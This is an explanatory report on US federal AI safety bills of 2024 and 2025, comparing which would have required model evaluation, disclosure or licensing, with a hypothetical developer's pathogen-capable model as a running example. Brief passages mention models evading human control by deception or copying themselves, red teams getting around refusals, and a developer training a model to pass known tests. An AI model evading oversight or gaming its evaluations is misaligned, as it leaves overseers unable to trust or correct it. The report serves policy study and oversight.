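# US federal AI safety bills of 2024 and 2025: which required evaluation, disclosure or licensing

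## What do evaluation, disclosure and licensing mean in a bill?

In 2024 and 2025, members of the United States Congress introduced the first federal bills aimed at the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. None has become law. The bills differ mainly in what they would have required of companies around a model's release. Some would have required evaluation, which is structured testing for dangerous abilities or behavior. Some would have required disclosure, which means giving specified information to the government, the public or a business customer. The most far-reaching requirement is a license, which is official permission that a company must hold before it may develop or release a model. A bill can contain one of these requirements without the others, so a company might have to give the government a full test report but not need permission to release the model.

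### How a proposal becomes law

Federal AI proposals can take the form of frameworks, discussion drafts or introduced bills. A framework states aims but has no statutory wording, so nobody can work out from it exactly whom a law would cover or what the penalties would be. Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, released the SAFE Innovation Framework in 2023, which FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* described as covering both the regulation and the nurturing of the technology. A discussion draft has statutory wording, but its drafters can still change it freely as comments come in, and it can't move toward a vote in that form because no member has introduced it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions both a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of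 2026, and an introduced bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356 in the House of Representatives).

A bill faces a long process after introduction and can stop at any stage. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), the chamber refers a new bill to the committee that handles its subject. Each committee receives far more bills than it can pursue, and its chair chooses which ones get attention. Those bills may get a hearing, with outside witnesses, and then a markup, a meeting at which committee members vote on amendments and on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. A bill that reaches the full chamber may still not get a vote. In the House, the majority party's leaders largely control the schedule, and most bills they bring up go through a fast procedure that bars floor amendments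 and requires two-thirds of the votes. In the Senate, a simple majority can pass a bill, but ending debate to allow that vote usually takes 60 of the 100 senators. Both chambers must agree on identical text. The president then has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

A bill can become law only during the two-year Congress in which a member introduced it. The 118th Congress ended in January 2025, and its unfinished AI bills lapsed. A sponsor who wanted to continue had to reintroduce the text under a new number. A committee therefore had only a few weeks to consider a bill that a senator introduced in December 2024. Bills from 2025 belong to the 119th Congress and will lapse in January 2027 unless enacted.

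### Frontier models, training compute and red-teaming

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Because the term is relative, a drafter has to define it by something a company can check. One option is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Several bills set the threshold at 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. A company can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, but it can't know what the model can do until someone tests it.

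A drafter can also define the group by what a model can do. President Joe Biden's order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), did this with the term "dual-use foundation model". The term covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. (Parameters are roughly the same as model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.) The order's examples were making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons much easier for non-experts to obtain, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. Safeguards did not take a model out of the definition, so a model that could explain how to make a nerve agent still counted even if its developer had trained it to refuse.

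In red-teaming, one of several forms of evaluation, people try to make a model do harm or fail. A red team might spend weeks looking for wordings that get around a model's refusals. Another form of evaluation measures "uplift", meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without one. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, has a draft guide to uplift studies open for comment until February 2027.

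### Evaluation: who tests, and whether the company can refuse

Suppose a company called Larkfield has finished training a frontier model and plans to sell access to it starting March 1. If someone removes the model's refusals, it can guide a novice through much of the work of growing a dangerous pathogen. Larkfield has not yet checked for this ability.

If testing is voluntary, Larkfield can choose whether to test. Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026, takes this voluntary approach. It asks developers to let the government examine new systems for 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Rozen reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) that the administration settled the details of the accompanying tests in August. Those tests measure hacking ability, so they would not detect Larkfield's pathogen problem.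 The Congressional Research Service said the order could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define the covered models narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the danger.

A self-testing requirement obliges Larkfield to test, but unless the bill or an agency prescribes the tests, Larkfield chooses them and judges the results. It could comply by filing a thorough study that covers only cyberattacks. The effect of a self-testing bill therefore often depends on which risks it lists and whether an official body writes the test method.

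An outside audit is done by people who do not gain from the model's release, though a bill has to settle who picks and pays them. What they can learn also depends heavily on their access. An auditor who can only type questions into the finished product will mostly get refusals, while one who has the weights can remove the refusals and test what the model can do. Some bills of 2026 would have the government license private auditors as "independent verification organizations".

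At the far end of the range, government staff do the testing. They can draw on classified knowledge of weapons that a private auditor lacks. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares this to car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with test dummies into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards.

This ordering doesn't show whether a company may refuse a test, which is a separate matter from who runs it. Federal employees already test frontier models, but only by agreement with the developers, so Larkfield could have government scientists in its offices in February without being under any legal duty. Whoever finds the pathogen result, it does not by itself change the release date, because a bill that requires only evaluation leaves that decision to Larkfield.

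### Disclosure: who receives the information

Suppose the tests took place and Larkfield's report contains the pathogen result. Without a disclosure duty, Larkfield can keep the result private. If the bill requires disclosure to business customers, a hospital that builds a service on the model learns the model's limits and known failures, though perhaps not the weapons material. If the bill requires disclosure to a regulator, officials learn of the result and can warn other agencies. If it requires disclosure to the public, researchers, journalists and competitors can read the result, but so can anyone who wants to grow the pathogen. For that reason, even supporters of publication usually accept some redaction.

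Most disclosure duties exempt trade secrets, and the breadth of the exemption can determine how useful the disclosure is. A narrow exemption lets Larkfield withhold its weights and training methods. A broad one that lets the company judge what is secret might allow it to redact the test method and disclose only that the model passed. A regulator can receive the full version while the public gets a summary.

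Developers can disclose information to the government without the public seeing it. NIST's agreements with the developers Anthropic and OpenAI provided for early access to their models but, as the Congressional Research Service noted, not for public transparency about the tests. The voluntary testing framework of August 2026 was still unpublished a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for the records and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the White House then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. By contrast, NTIA, the Commerce Department's advisory agency on telecommunications, had recommended testing models before release if a company plans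 to publish their weights, and making the results public as far as possible.

The Congressional Research Service warned that attackers could target a federal store of sensitive model details and cyber-threat data.

### Control over release: what happens if officials do nothing

Testing and disclosure provide information about the model, and release control determines who may act on that information. The forms of release control are easiest to tell apart by what happens on March 1 if the government has not responded.

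| Form of control | What Larkfield must do | If officials are silent on March 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | The release goes ahead |
| Self-certification | Sign a formal statement that the model meets a standard | The release goes ahead, and Larkfield answers for a false statement |
| Deployment veto | Usually, notify the government and wait out a review period | The release goes ahead |
| License | Apply and obtain permission | The release would be illegal |

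American law already uses both ends of this range for other products. A carmaker may sell a new model once the company itself certifies that it meets federal safety standards, while a drug company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it.

A deployment veto requires the government to notice the pathogen result, find legal grounds and act in time, whereas a license requires Larkfield to show that the model is fit for release. The difference can be small in practice. A veto with a long waiting period and loose grounds would affect Larkfield much as a license would, and a license that an agency must grant within 30 days unless it finds a specific danger would work much like a veto. The label in a bill's title or press release is therefore a poor guide to its effect compared with the deadline and the burden of proof.

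Trump's order of June 2026 falls well below the top of this range. Defense One (2026) reported that it forbids federal agencies to impose licensing or preclearance on AI products and asks for 30 days of early access, down from 90 in an earlier outline. The order binds agencies but not Congress, which could still enact a license. The Congressional Research Service records that the same administration, without a licensing system, required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A suspension can apply to a model that people already use, so a bill with no control before release may still leave a recall possible.

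### The federal baseline

When Congress began drafting, the main federal policy on frontier models was a set of voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which the White House announced on July 21, 2023. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), lists eight obligations, starting with internal and external red-teaming for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns. Others dealt with sharing information about risks and with cybersecurity. Eight more companies joined in September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) specified that independent experts would carry out part of the testing before release. The commitments had no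 legal force. CNAS (2023), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, pointed to an accompanying document that limited them to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which excluded products already on sale that July.

Biden added a legal duty on October 30, 2023 with Executive Order 14110. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing dual-use foundation models or intended to. According to the Federal Register text, a company had to report its training activities and how it secured them, who owned and held the model's weights, how it protected those weights, and how the model had performed in red-team tests. Until NIST wrote testing guidance, the company had to report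 the results of any tests it had conducted on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself.

The interim reporting threshold for models was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. A cluster of that size, running continuously at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10^26 operations in just under twelve days.

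If Larkfield had planned its release for March 2024, during the interim period, it would have had to tell the government about the pathogen result only if it had run that test. The reporting provision did not require publication or allow the Commerce Department to hold up the release. In the bills' terms, the order required disclosure to the government, little evaluation and no license.

Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term. A president can cancel a predecessor's order alone, but only Congress can repeal a statute, which is a strong practical reason to put such duties in a bill. Sponsors wrote the 2024 bills while the order was in force and the 2025 bills after the federal reporting duty had ended.

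The government's AI testing body continued after the change of president. The Biden administration had announced the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and placed it within NIST, and the institute signed the early-access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the center would be industry's main government contact for testing, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign models and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. Lutnick had said of the plan a week earlier, "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's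 *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. CAISI later signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as well, but it has no power to make a developer submit a model.

By October 2026 the center was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Its role on paper is almost word for word the one from 2025, but its circumstances are worse. ABC News put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reported that it had no permanent leader and that officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there.

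In June 2026 the administration also reportedly told the center to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. The halt does not seem to be total, since NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on June 16, after the reported instruction.

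## Which bills required which of the three?

Of the eleven bills in the table, four would have made companies test their AI systems, and only two of those four, S.5616 and S.2938, singled out frontier models. Five would have made companies give information to the government or the public. None would have created a general license. The strongest controls over release were a power for a Commerce Department official to block a model, in S.5616, and a ban on release by any developer that stayed out of a federal testing program, in S.2938. (S. marks a Senate bill and H.R. a House bill.)

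| Number and date | Lead sponsors | Who is covered | Evaluation | Disclosure | Control over release | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S.5616, Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, Dec. 2024 | Romney (R) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Self-test, designed by government | To Commerce | Deployment veto | Introduced |
| S.2938, AI Risk Evaluation Act, Sept. 2025 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Government test | To Energy, on request | No release without taking part in testing | Introduced |
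| S.3312, AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, Nov. 2023, reported Dec. 2024 | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D) | Mainly deployers, in high-stakes uses | Self-test | To Commerce | Self-certification | Cleared committee |
| AI Civil Rights Act: S.5152, Sept. 2024; S.3308 and H.R.6356, Dec. 2025 | Markey (D), Clarke (D) | Developers and deployers, in major life decisions | Self-check, then outside audit if harm is plausible | Report to FTC, summary to public | Self-certification | Introduced |
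| H.R.6881, AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, Dec. 2023 | Beyer (D), Eshoo (D) | Providers of widely used foundation models | None | To FTC and public | None | Introduced |
| S.2081, RISE Act, June 2025 | Lummis (R) | Developers that want immunity from some lawsuits | None | To public, in exchange for immunity | None | Introduced |
| S.1792, AI Whistleblower Protection Act, May 2025 | Grassley (R) | Employers of AI workers | None | None, but protects workers who report | None | Introduced |
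| S.4178, Future of AI Innovation Act, Apr. 2024 | Cantwell (D), Young (R) | Volunteers | Voluntary | None | None | Cleared committee |
| S.4769, VET AI Act, July 2024 | Hickenlooper (D), Capito (R) | Volunteers | Voluntary | None | None | Cleared committee |
| S.3162, TEST AI Act, Oct. 2023 | Luján (D) | Volunteers | Voluntary | None | None | Cleared committee |
| H.R.9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act, Sept. 2024 | Obernolte (R) | Volunteers | Voluntary | None | None | Cleared committee |

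A deployer is a company that uses an AI system, such as a bank that scores loan applicants with one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices.

### How the grades work

Each grade records the most demanding duty that a bill's operative text would have placed on a company once the required regulations were in force. Findings, statements of purpose and press releases do not count, because no court could enforce them. For example, Senator Cynthia Lummis's office wrote in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that the RISE Act "requires AI developers to publicly disclose model specifications". According to LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), however, a developer has to publish those documents only to qualify for immunity from lawsuits.

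S.3312 required reports and certification and provided for fines, though Senator John Thune's description could make it sound less strict. When the bill cleared committee, he called for rules that would "limit government intervention", according to *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (2024).

In the evaluation column, "none" means that a company could lawfully release a system without testing it. "Voluntary" means that the government would have offered tests, or published methods, that a company could ignore. "Self-test" means that the company must test but may use its own staff, even where officials design the test, as they would have under the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S.5616). The *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2024* would have required an outside audit only after the company's own preliminary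 check found that harm was plausible.

"Government test" means that a federal program does the testing and the company must take part. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S.2938) gets this grade because it requires every covered developer to participate, although a later section describing the program uses the word "offer". The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (H.R.6881) gets "none" because it contained no duty to run tests. It would have had the FTC consider making companies report how their models performed on benchmarks, including on questions about biological synthesis and cybersecurity.

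The disclosure column shows who would receive the information, and "on request" means a company could wait until officials asked. The column leaves out what one company must tell another, although S.3312 and the AI Civil Rights Act would have required developers to share technical information with the businesses using their systems. Exemptions for trade secrets do not change a grade. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act gets "none" because it would protect employees who choose to report a danger but would not require employers to report anything.

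Self-certification and a deployment veto would both let Larkfield, the imaginary developer with the pathogen result, release its model if officials did nothing. S.2938, by contrast, would make the release illegal if Larkfield refused to take part in the testing or withheld its weights when the Energy Department asked for them. If it cooperated, it could release the model even after federal testers found the pathogen result, because the bill gives the department no power to reject a model.

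The official print of S.3312 contains two versions because the Senate Commerce Committee replaced the whole text. The old version comes first, marked as deleted, and the grades follow the new one. The new version changed the heading "Self-Certification of Compliance" to "Certification of Compliance", but the company itself would still have certified its system to the Commerce Secretary. Another clause would have barred the Secretary from blocking a system's release because of the contents of the company's risk report. The Secretary could have banned a company from deploying a system if the company had intentionally broken the law. This ban was a penalty rather than a control over release, since it depended on the company's conduct and not on how dangerous the system was.

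In the last column, "Introduced" means that a member filed the bill but no committee voted to send it on, and "Cleared committee" means that a committee did. The four voluntary bills and S.3312 cleared committee, but none of the five received a floor vote. The committee approved S.3312 on July 31, 2024 but did not formally report it until December 18, according to Bill Sponsor's *Artificial Intelligence Research Innovation and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023). That left 16 days before the Congress ended. The official record of the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* lists four Republicans and four Democrats as sponsors of S.3312.

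S.5616 was introduced a day later, on December 19, so its lack of progress is weak evidence of how much support it had. The 2024 version of the AI Civil Rights Act also lapsed in committee (GovExec, 2025). Senator Ed Markey reintroduced it in December 2025 as S.3308, and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the House version, H.R.6356. H.R.6881 never left the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiList's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (2023). Representative Don Beyer introduced a successor, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, in March 2026.

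### The voluntary bills

Four bills would have expanded the government's capacity to test AI without requiring any developer to submit to testing. The most developed was the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (S.4178). Its lead sponsors were Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and Todd Young, a Republican. Three more senators from each party and one independent also sponsored it.

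S.4178 would have written the AI Safety Institute into law, making it harder for a later administration to change. Under the version the committee reported in December 2024, the institute would have helped companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. It would have cataloged existing tests, checked whether they worked, supported red-teaming and published advice on protecting models from attack. It could have used only public information and what companies chose to provide, and the text ruled out any new enforcement power.

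Under a separate part of the bill, NIST and the Energy Department would have jointly run testbeds, which are facilities for rigorous, repeatable tests. The testbeds would have had access to the national laboratories and, if necessary, to classified facilities. Their priorities included cyberattacks that an AI system could carry out on its own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Companies selling foundation models, or agents and robots built on them, could have submitted their products for testing. Larkfield's pathogen problem falls within those priorities, and a national laboratory would have been a good place to find it. But the bill would not have required Larkfield to submit its model for testing or prevented it from releasing the model afterward.

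The bill also gave companies much control over what stayed secret. If Larkfield handed over its own test report and marked it confidential, only Larkfield and the institute could have seen it. The public could not have obtained it through a freedom of information request, and other agencies could have received only aggregated information that did not identify the company. The testbed program similarly limited access to the company and NIST. Read literally, that rule shut out the Energy Department, which was supposed to run the program jointly. Money was another constraint, because an agency would normally have had to cover the cost of using the national laboratories' computers and experts.

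The institute's role narrowed as the bill moved through committee. The April 2024 version listed research into model safety, regular evaluations of model capabilities, and guidelines to help agencies track incidents in which AI caused harm. The December version dropped all three from its list of the institute's functions and replaced "safe development" with "reliable and secure development". However, it cut the deadline for setting up the institute from a year to 90 days.

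The AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R.9497) was the House's closest equivalent. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in September 2024, and the House Science Committee approved it the same month. It would have created a center at NIST to research the reliability and security of AI systems and develop voluntary guidance and evaluation methods. The center's proposed name left out the word "safety", and the Commerce Department dropped the word from the institute's name nine months later.

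The VET AI Act and the TEST AI Act covered narrower parts of the same work. LegiPlex's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2023), a page on a bill-tracking site, lists them as S.4769 and S.3162. In the VET ("Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy") AI Act, Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito wanted NIST to write voluntary specifications for checking an AI system, for both developers' own staff and outside evaluators. An advisory committee would have recommended qualifications for the outside evaluators. This would have helped companies that wanted an audit find an auditor they could trust, but it would not have required any company to hire one.

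Senator Ben Ray Luján's TEST AI Act would have had NIST and the Energy Department cooperate on testbeds and use them to develop better ways of measuring AI systems. S.4178 contained a broader version of the same idea, so enacting S.4178 alone would have achieved most of what Luján's bill set out to do.

These sponsors preferred voluntary standards partly because the science of AI testing was unsettled. A compulsory test needs an agreed method and some idea of what counts as failing, and S.4178 would have had the institute start by finding out which existing tests worked. If Congress had fixed a test in law before that work was done, companies might have spent heavily to pass a test that did not measure danger. S.3312 dealt with the same problem by postponing certification until the Commerce Department had written standards.

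The sponsors of S.4178 also worried about cost and competition. The bill's official title includes the aim of "ensuring companies of all sizes can succeed and thrive", and the bill opens with the statement that AI policy should maximize the technology's potential. A fixed testing cost is a smaller burden for Google than for a startup. The secrecy rules and the lack of enforcement power suggest that the sponsors also wanted companies to cooperate, since a developer is more likely to show its unreleased model to a federal scientist who cannot fine it.

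The findings of S.5616 point to the weakness of relying on voluntary participation, citing testimony from a September 2023 Senate hearing that the government might lack the authority to respond to extreme risks from frontier models. S.4178 would have improved the government's knowledge of those risks but not its authority to respond to them.

### Bills that used other tools

Two bills from September 2025 were meant to influence developers without requiring evaluation, disclosure or licensing. According to Faegre Drinker's *California's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025), the AI LEAD Act (S.2937), from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as "products" and let the US attorney general, state attorneys general and individuals sue developers and deployers over the harm they cause. A developer could still release an untested model but might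 have to defend that decision in court. The SANDBOX Act (S.2750), from Senator Ted Cruz, would let a company apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for a waiver from federal regulations that affect its AI product, if it showed that the benefits outweighed the risks. Waivers would last two years and, according to Faegre Drinker, could be renewed for up to ten. They would matter most in fields with many federal rules, such as medicine and finance, because in 2025 no federal rule required developers to test frontier models.

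The table leaves out bills on deepfakes and children's chatbots, such as the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act listed in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), because they restrict particular content or products rather than the release of frontier models. It also leaves out bills on chip exports because they control who can buy the hardware, regardless of which models the buyer trains.

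## How would the 2024 Romney bill have screened a model?

The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S.5616) would have required the developer of a frontier model to test it for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks before releasing it. Federal officials would have designed the test, but the developer would have run it and sent them the results. The officials would then have had up to 90 days for a review and could have prohibited the release if they found the safeguards too weak. Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced the bill with another Republican, two Democrats and an independent.

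### The office and its head

The bill would have assigned the screening to a new AI Safety Review Office, which the Commerce Department would have had to set up within 180 days of enactment. The president would have appointed its head, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Safety, with the Senate's consent. The under secretary would have needed experience in national security but not in AI. The staff would have had to include experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. Eight agencies, including the National Security Agency and the National Nuclear Security Administration, would each have lent the office at least one employee for at least a year.

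Federal pay scales make it hard to hire people whom AI companies also want, so the bill would have let the under secretary appoint and pay up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules. That limit applied only to these special hires, not to the whole staff, although *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (Center for AI Policy, 2024) described a team of 50 technical experts.

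Because a statute would have created the office, an administration could not have reshaped it as easily as it has reshaped CAISI, the existing testing center. A president could still have dismissed the under secretary, but the law would have given that official the power to block a model, and the Senate would have had to approve a permanent successor.

The bill would have authorized $50 million for the office without specifying a period, but Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate law. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would authorize $100 million a year for three years for CAISI, FedScoop reported, although the center's guidelines and standards would be voluntary.

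### Duties during training

Some duties would have applied long before release, because the bill treated a company as a developer once it took steps to start a training run. The bill gave the under secretary a year to issue standards for red-teaming and "other appropriate techniques". The standards could cover only ways to reduce CBRN and cyber risks during development and training, including when choosing and processing training data. The office could have told Larkfield, the imaginary developer, to remove papers on making viruses more transmissible from its data, or to red-team partly trained versions of its model. Larkfield would have had to comply and report on how it did so.

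The bill's red-teaming standards were compulsory, though the sponsors' summary makes them sound gentler. Senator Hassan's office wrote in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* that the bill would "help" developers identify best practices for red-teaming. A separate provision let NIST's AI Safety Institute offer advice and technical assistance.

Developers would also have had to follow cybersecurity standards for protecting model weights. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would have written or chosen these standards with the NSA, NIST and the new office. Anyone who stole Larkfield's weights could run the model even if officials later blocked its release. The bill gave CISA no deadline for producing the standards.

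### What the test would have measured

The bill also gave the under secretary a year to design the test, which Hassan's office called a "take-home test". The test had to assess whether a model could produce outputs that raised CBRN or cyber risks above a "baseline risk", defined as a measure of a person's ability to create such a threat without access to a covered frontier model.

An uplift study is one way to measure the difference. Suppose the office gives volunteers a task of 20 steps, each a harmless stand-in for part of the work of growing a pathogen. If they complete an average of 5 steps with textbooks and the internet, and 13 with Larkfield's model, the model adds 8 steps to the baseline of 5.

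The bill left much of this to the office. It did not specify whether the "person" was a novice or a trained virologist, though a model might greatly help a novice while barely helping a virologist. It also did not specify how large an increase was too large.

The bill's baseline excludes every covered frontier model, not just the one under test, so Larkfield could not have defended its model by showing that a rival already sold one with the same abilities. The volunteers could, however, have used models too small for the bill to cover. As small models improved, the baseline would have risen, and an unchanged frontier model would have appeared to add less danger.

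The office had to write standardized rubrics, or scoring guides, for judging from the test results whether a model had sufficient safeguards against dangerous outputs. A dangerous ability alone would not have failed a model. Larkfield's model might have passed despite its knowledge of pathogens if it consistently refused dangerous requests. That would make some sense if Larkfield sold access through its own servers, but if it published the weights, anyone with the right skills could train the model to stop refusing. The test could cover a model's weights and training data, but the bill did not require the office to score a published model more strictly.

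The under secretary had to send the rubrics to Congress within a year of enactment. No clause required their publication.

### Larkfield's model goes through the process

If the president had signed the bill on January 2, 2025, the office would have had to open by July 1 and produce the test, the rubrics and the regulations by January 2, 2026. If it had opened on July 1, it would have had six months to do so.

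Larkfield runs the test in January 2026 and finds that its model greatly increases a novice's ability to grow a pathogen. The model's refusals stop most but not all dangerous requests. On January 30 Larkfield sends the office the results and written notice that it wants to release the model. It must send both whatever the results are. The under secretary accepts the notice on February 2, which starts the 90-day period. The bill set no deadline for acceptance, so a slow office could have delayed the start.

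At this stage, the bill provides that the under secretary "may initiate a review", but it does not require one, even after a terrible test result. Without a review, the under secretary cannot prohibit the release, and Larkfield can go ahead on March 1 as planned.

If the office opens a review, its staff score Larkfield's results with the rubrics, decide whether the safeguards are sufficient and check that Larkfield has followed the bill's other rules. They can demand any additional material the under secretary considers necessary. They have until May 2 to finish, two months after the planned release.

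No clause expressly required Larkfield to wait for the review to finish. Once it had tested the model and submitted the results, as the bill required, it could argue that it was free to release on March 1 with the review still open. Another clause allowed, but did not require, the Commerce Secretary to issue regulations setting timelines for these duties, which could have included notice at least 90 days before release. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* reported that developers would have to give the office a 90-day window. The sponsors probably intended that, but Larkfield's lawyers would have looked first to the bill's text.

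The gap would have mattered most for published weights, since copies downloaded in March would still be in circulation after a prohibition in May. If Larkfield sold access through its own servers, the government could have argued that every new day of access was a deployment, because the bill's definition of "deploy" includes providing access. Larkfield would have answered that the power to prohibit applied to companies "seeking to deploy" a model, and that it had already deployed this one.

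Suppose Larkfield waits anyway. The review ends on April 30 with a finding that the model poses insufficiently mitigated biological risks to national security. The under secretary may now prohibit the release, but need not. The bill made notice within five days a condition of prohibiting a release, so the under secretary must notify Larkfield by May 5 and might lose the power to block the model if the notice is late. Larkfield is also entitled to an explanation. If it released the model despite a prohibition, it would face daily fines, and anyone who did so knowingly could go to prison.

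Larkfield retrains the model on safer data, strengthens its refusals and asks for a rereview on May 18. This time the office has to carry out the review, give it priority and finish by August 15. The bill did not require a rereview before an appeal to the Commerce Secretary, so Larkfield could also appeal immediately or after a second failure. If the model failed again on August 14 and Larkfield appealed on August 24, the Secretary would have until November 22 to decide, almost nine months after the original release date. The appeal would not be independent, because the Secretary is the under secretary's superior. The bill did not mention the courts, but general administrative law would probably have let Larkfield sue.

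If a review ran late, the bill would not have counted the model as approved, but it would not have held up the release either, so delay by officials would have helped Larkfield. Once the under secretary had prohibited a release, delay would have hurt Larkfield, because the ban would presumably have stayed in place until an official lifted it.

The bill contained no "presumption of approval", although the sponsors' summary promised one and the Center for AI Policy listed it among the bill's business-friendly features. The nearest equivalent was that a developer could release a model if nobody reviewed it, but once a review began, the bill did not require the under secretary to favor the developer in a close case. The summary also compared the process to CFIUS, the federal committee that reviews foreign purchases of American companies for threats to national security. The comparison is only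 partly accurate, because the government can force a buyer to undo a completed purchase, whereas S.5616 included no express power to withdraw a model after release.

### Data centers, chips and cloud services

The bill would also have required owners of the largest data centers for training frontier models to report each facility's location and owner to the office. They would not have had to report who was using the facility or for what. Unlike Biden's order, the bill did not require developers to announce new training runs. The office could have used the data center reports to identify where someone might be training an unreported model, but it would have needed other information to confirm it.

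Sellers of advanced chips and providers of cloud computing would have had to follow "know-your-customer" standards for foreign customers. They would have had to collect at least each customer's name, its internet address where applicable, the place where it would use the product, and information on its ultimate owners. They would also have had to report customers or transactions that might threaten national security.

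A Chinese firm might have avoided these checks entirely by buying chips through a subsidiary in Delaware, because the bill counted any company organized under American law as a US person. The problem the checks addressed remains. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that recent news of chip smuggling and export-control loopholes suggested that "vast quantities" of the most advanced American AI technology had reached China.

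### Should the developer run the test?

A developer can start testing sooner than anyone else because it already has the weights, the computers and the people who know the model best. Larkfield can run the test during training, when problems are easier to fix, and without sending the weights to another site, where someone might steal them. A small federal office could then spend its time on the models with worrying results. The Center for AI Policy wrote that the bill "buys us a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation".

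Speed has mattered politically too. In May 2026 Trump pulled an early draft of the order on voluntary testing, partly because of its longer review window, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*. An earlier outline of that order had allowed 90 days, the same length as the review in S.5616. But self-testing would have saved time only before Larkfield sent its notice, and the 90-day review would still have followed.

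Larkfield's results would have been open to doubt because the company profits from a good result. Tests for dangerous abilities depend heavily on effort, and a model will look safer to a tester who gives up after ten wordings of a question than to one who tries ten thousand. Larkfield would also have had access to the test, so it could have trained the model to refuse those exact questions, which might have made its report misleading even if it was accurate.

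Under S.5616, Larkfield would have tested its own model unsupervised. Critics call this kind of arrangement self-grading, though the office would have assessed the results if it opened a review. The under secretary's right to demand materials might have extended to the weights, which would have let federal staff repeat the test. But the bill did not say so, and the review it described was an assessment of the developer's own results. Congress would at least have learned from an annual report how many models the office reviewed and with what outcome.

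Americans for Responsible Innovation praised S.5616 when it came out. In September 2026, it and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that auditing "must be both mandatory and conducted independently" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The groups argued that, since the bill came out, AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

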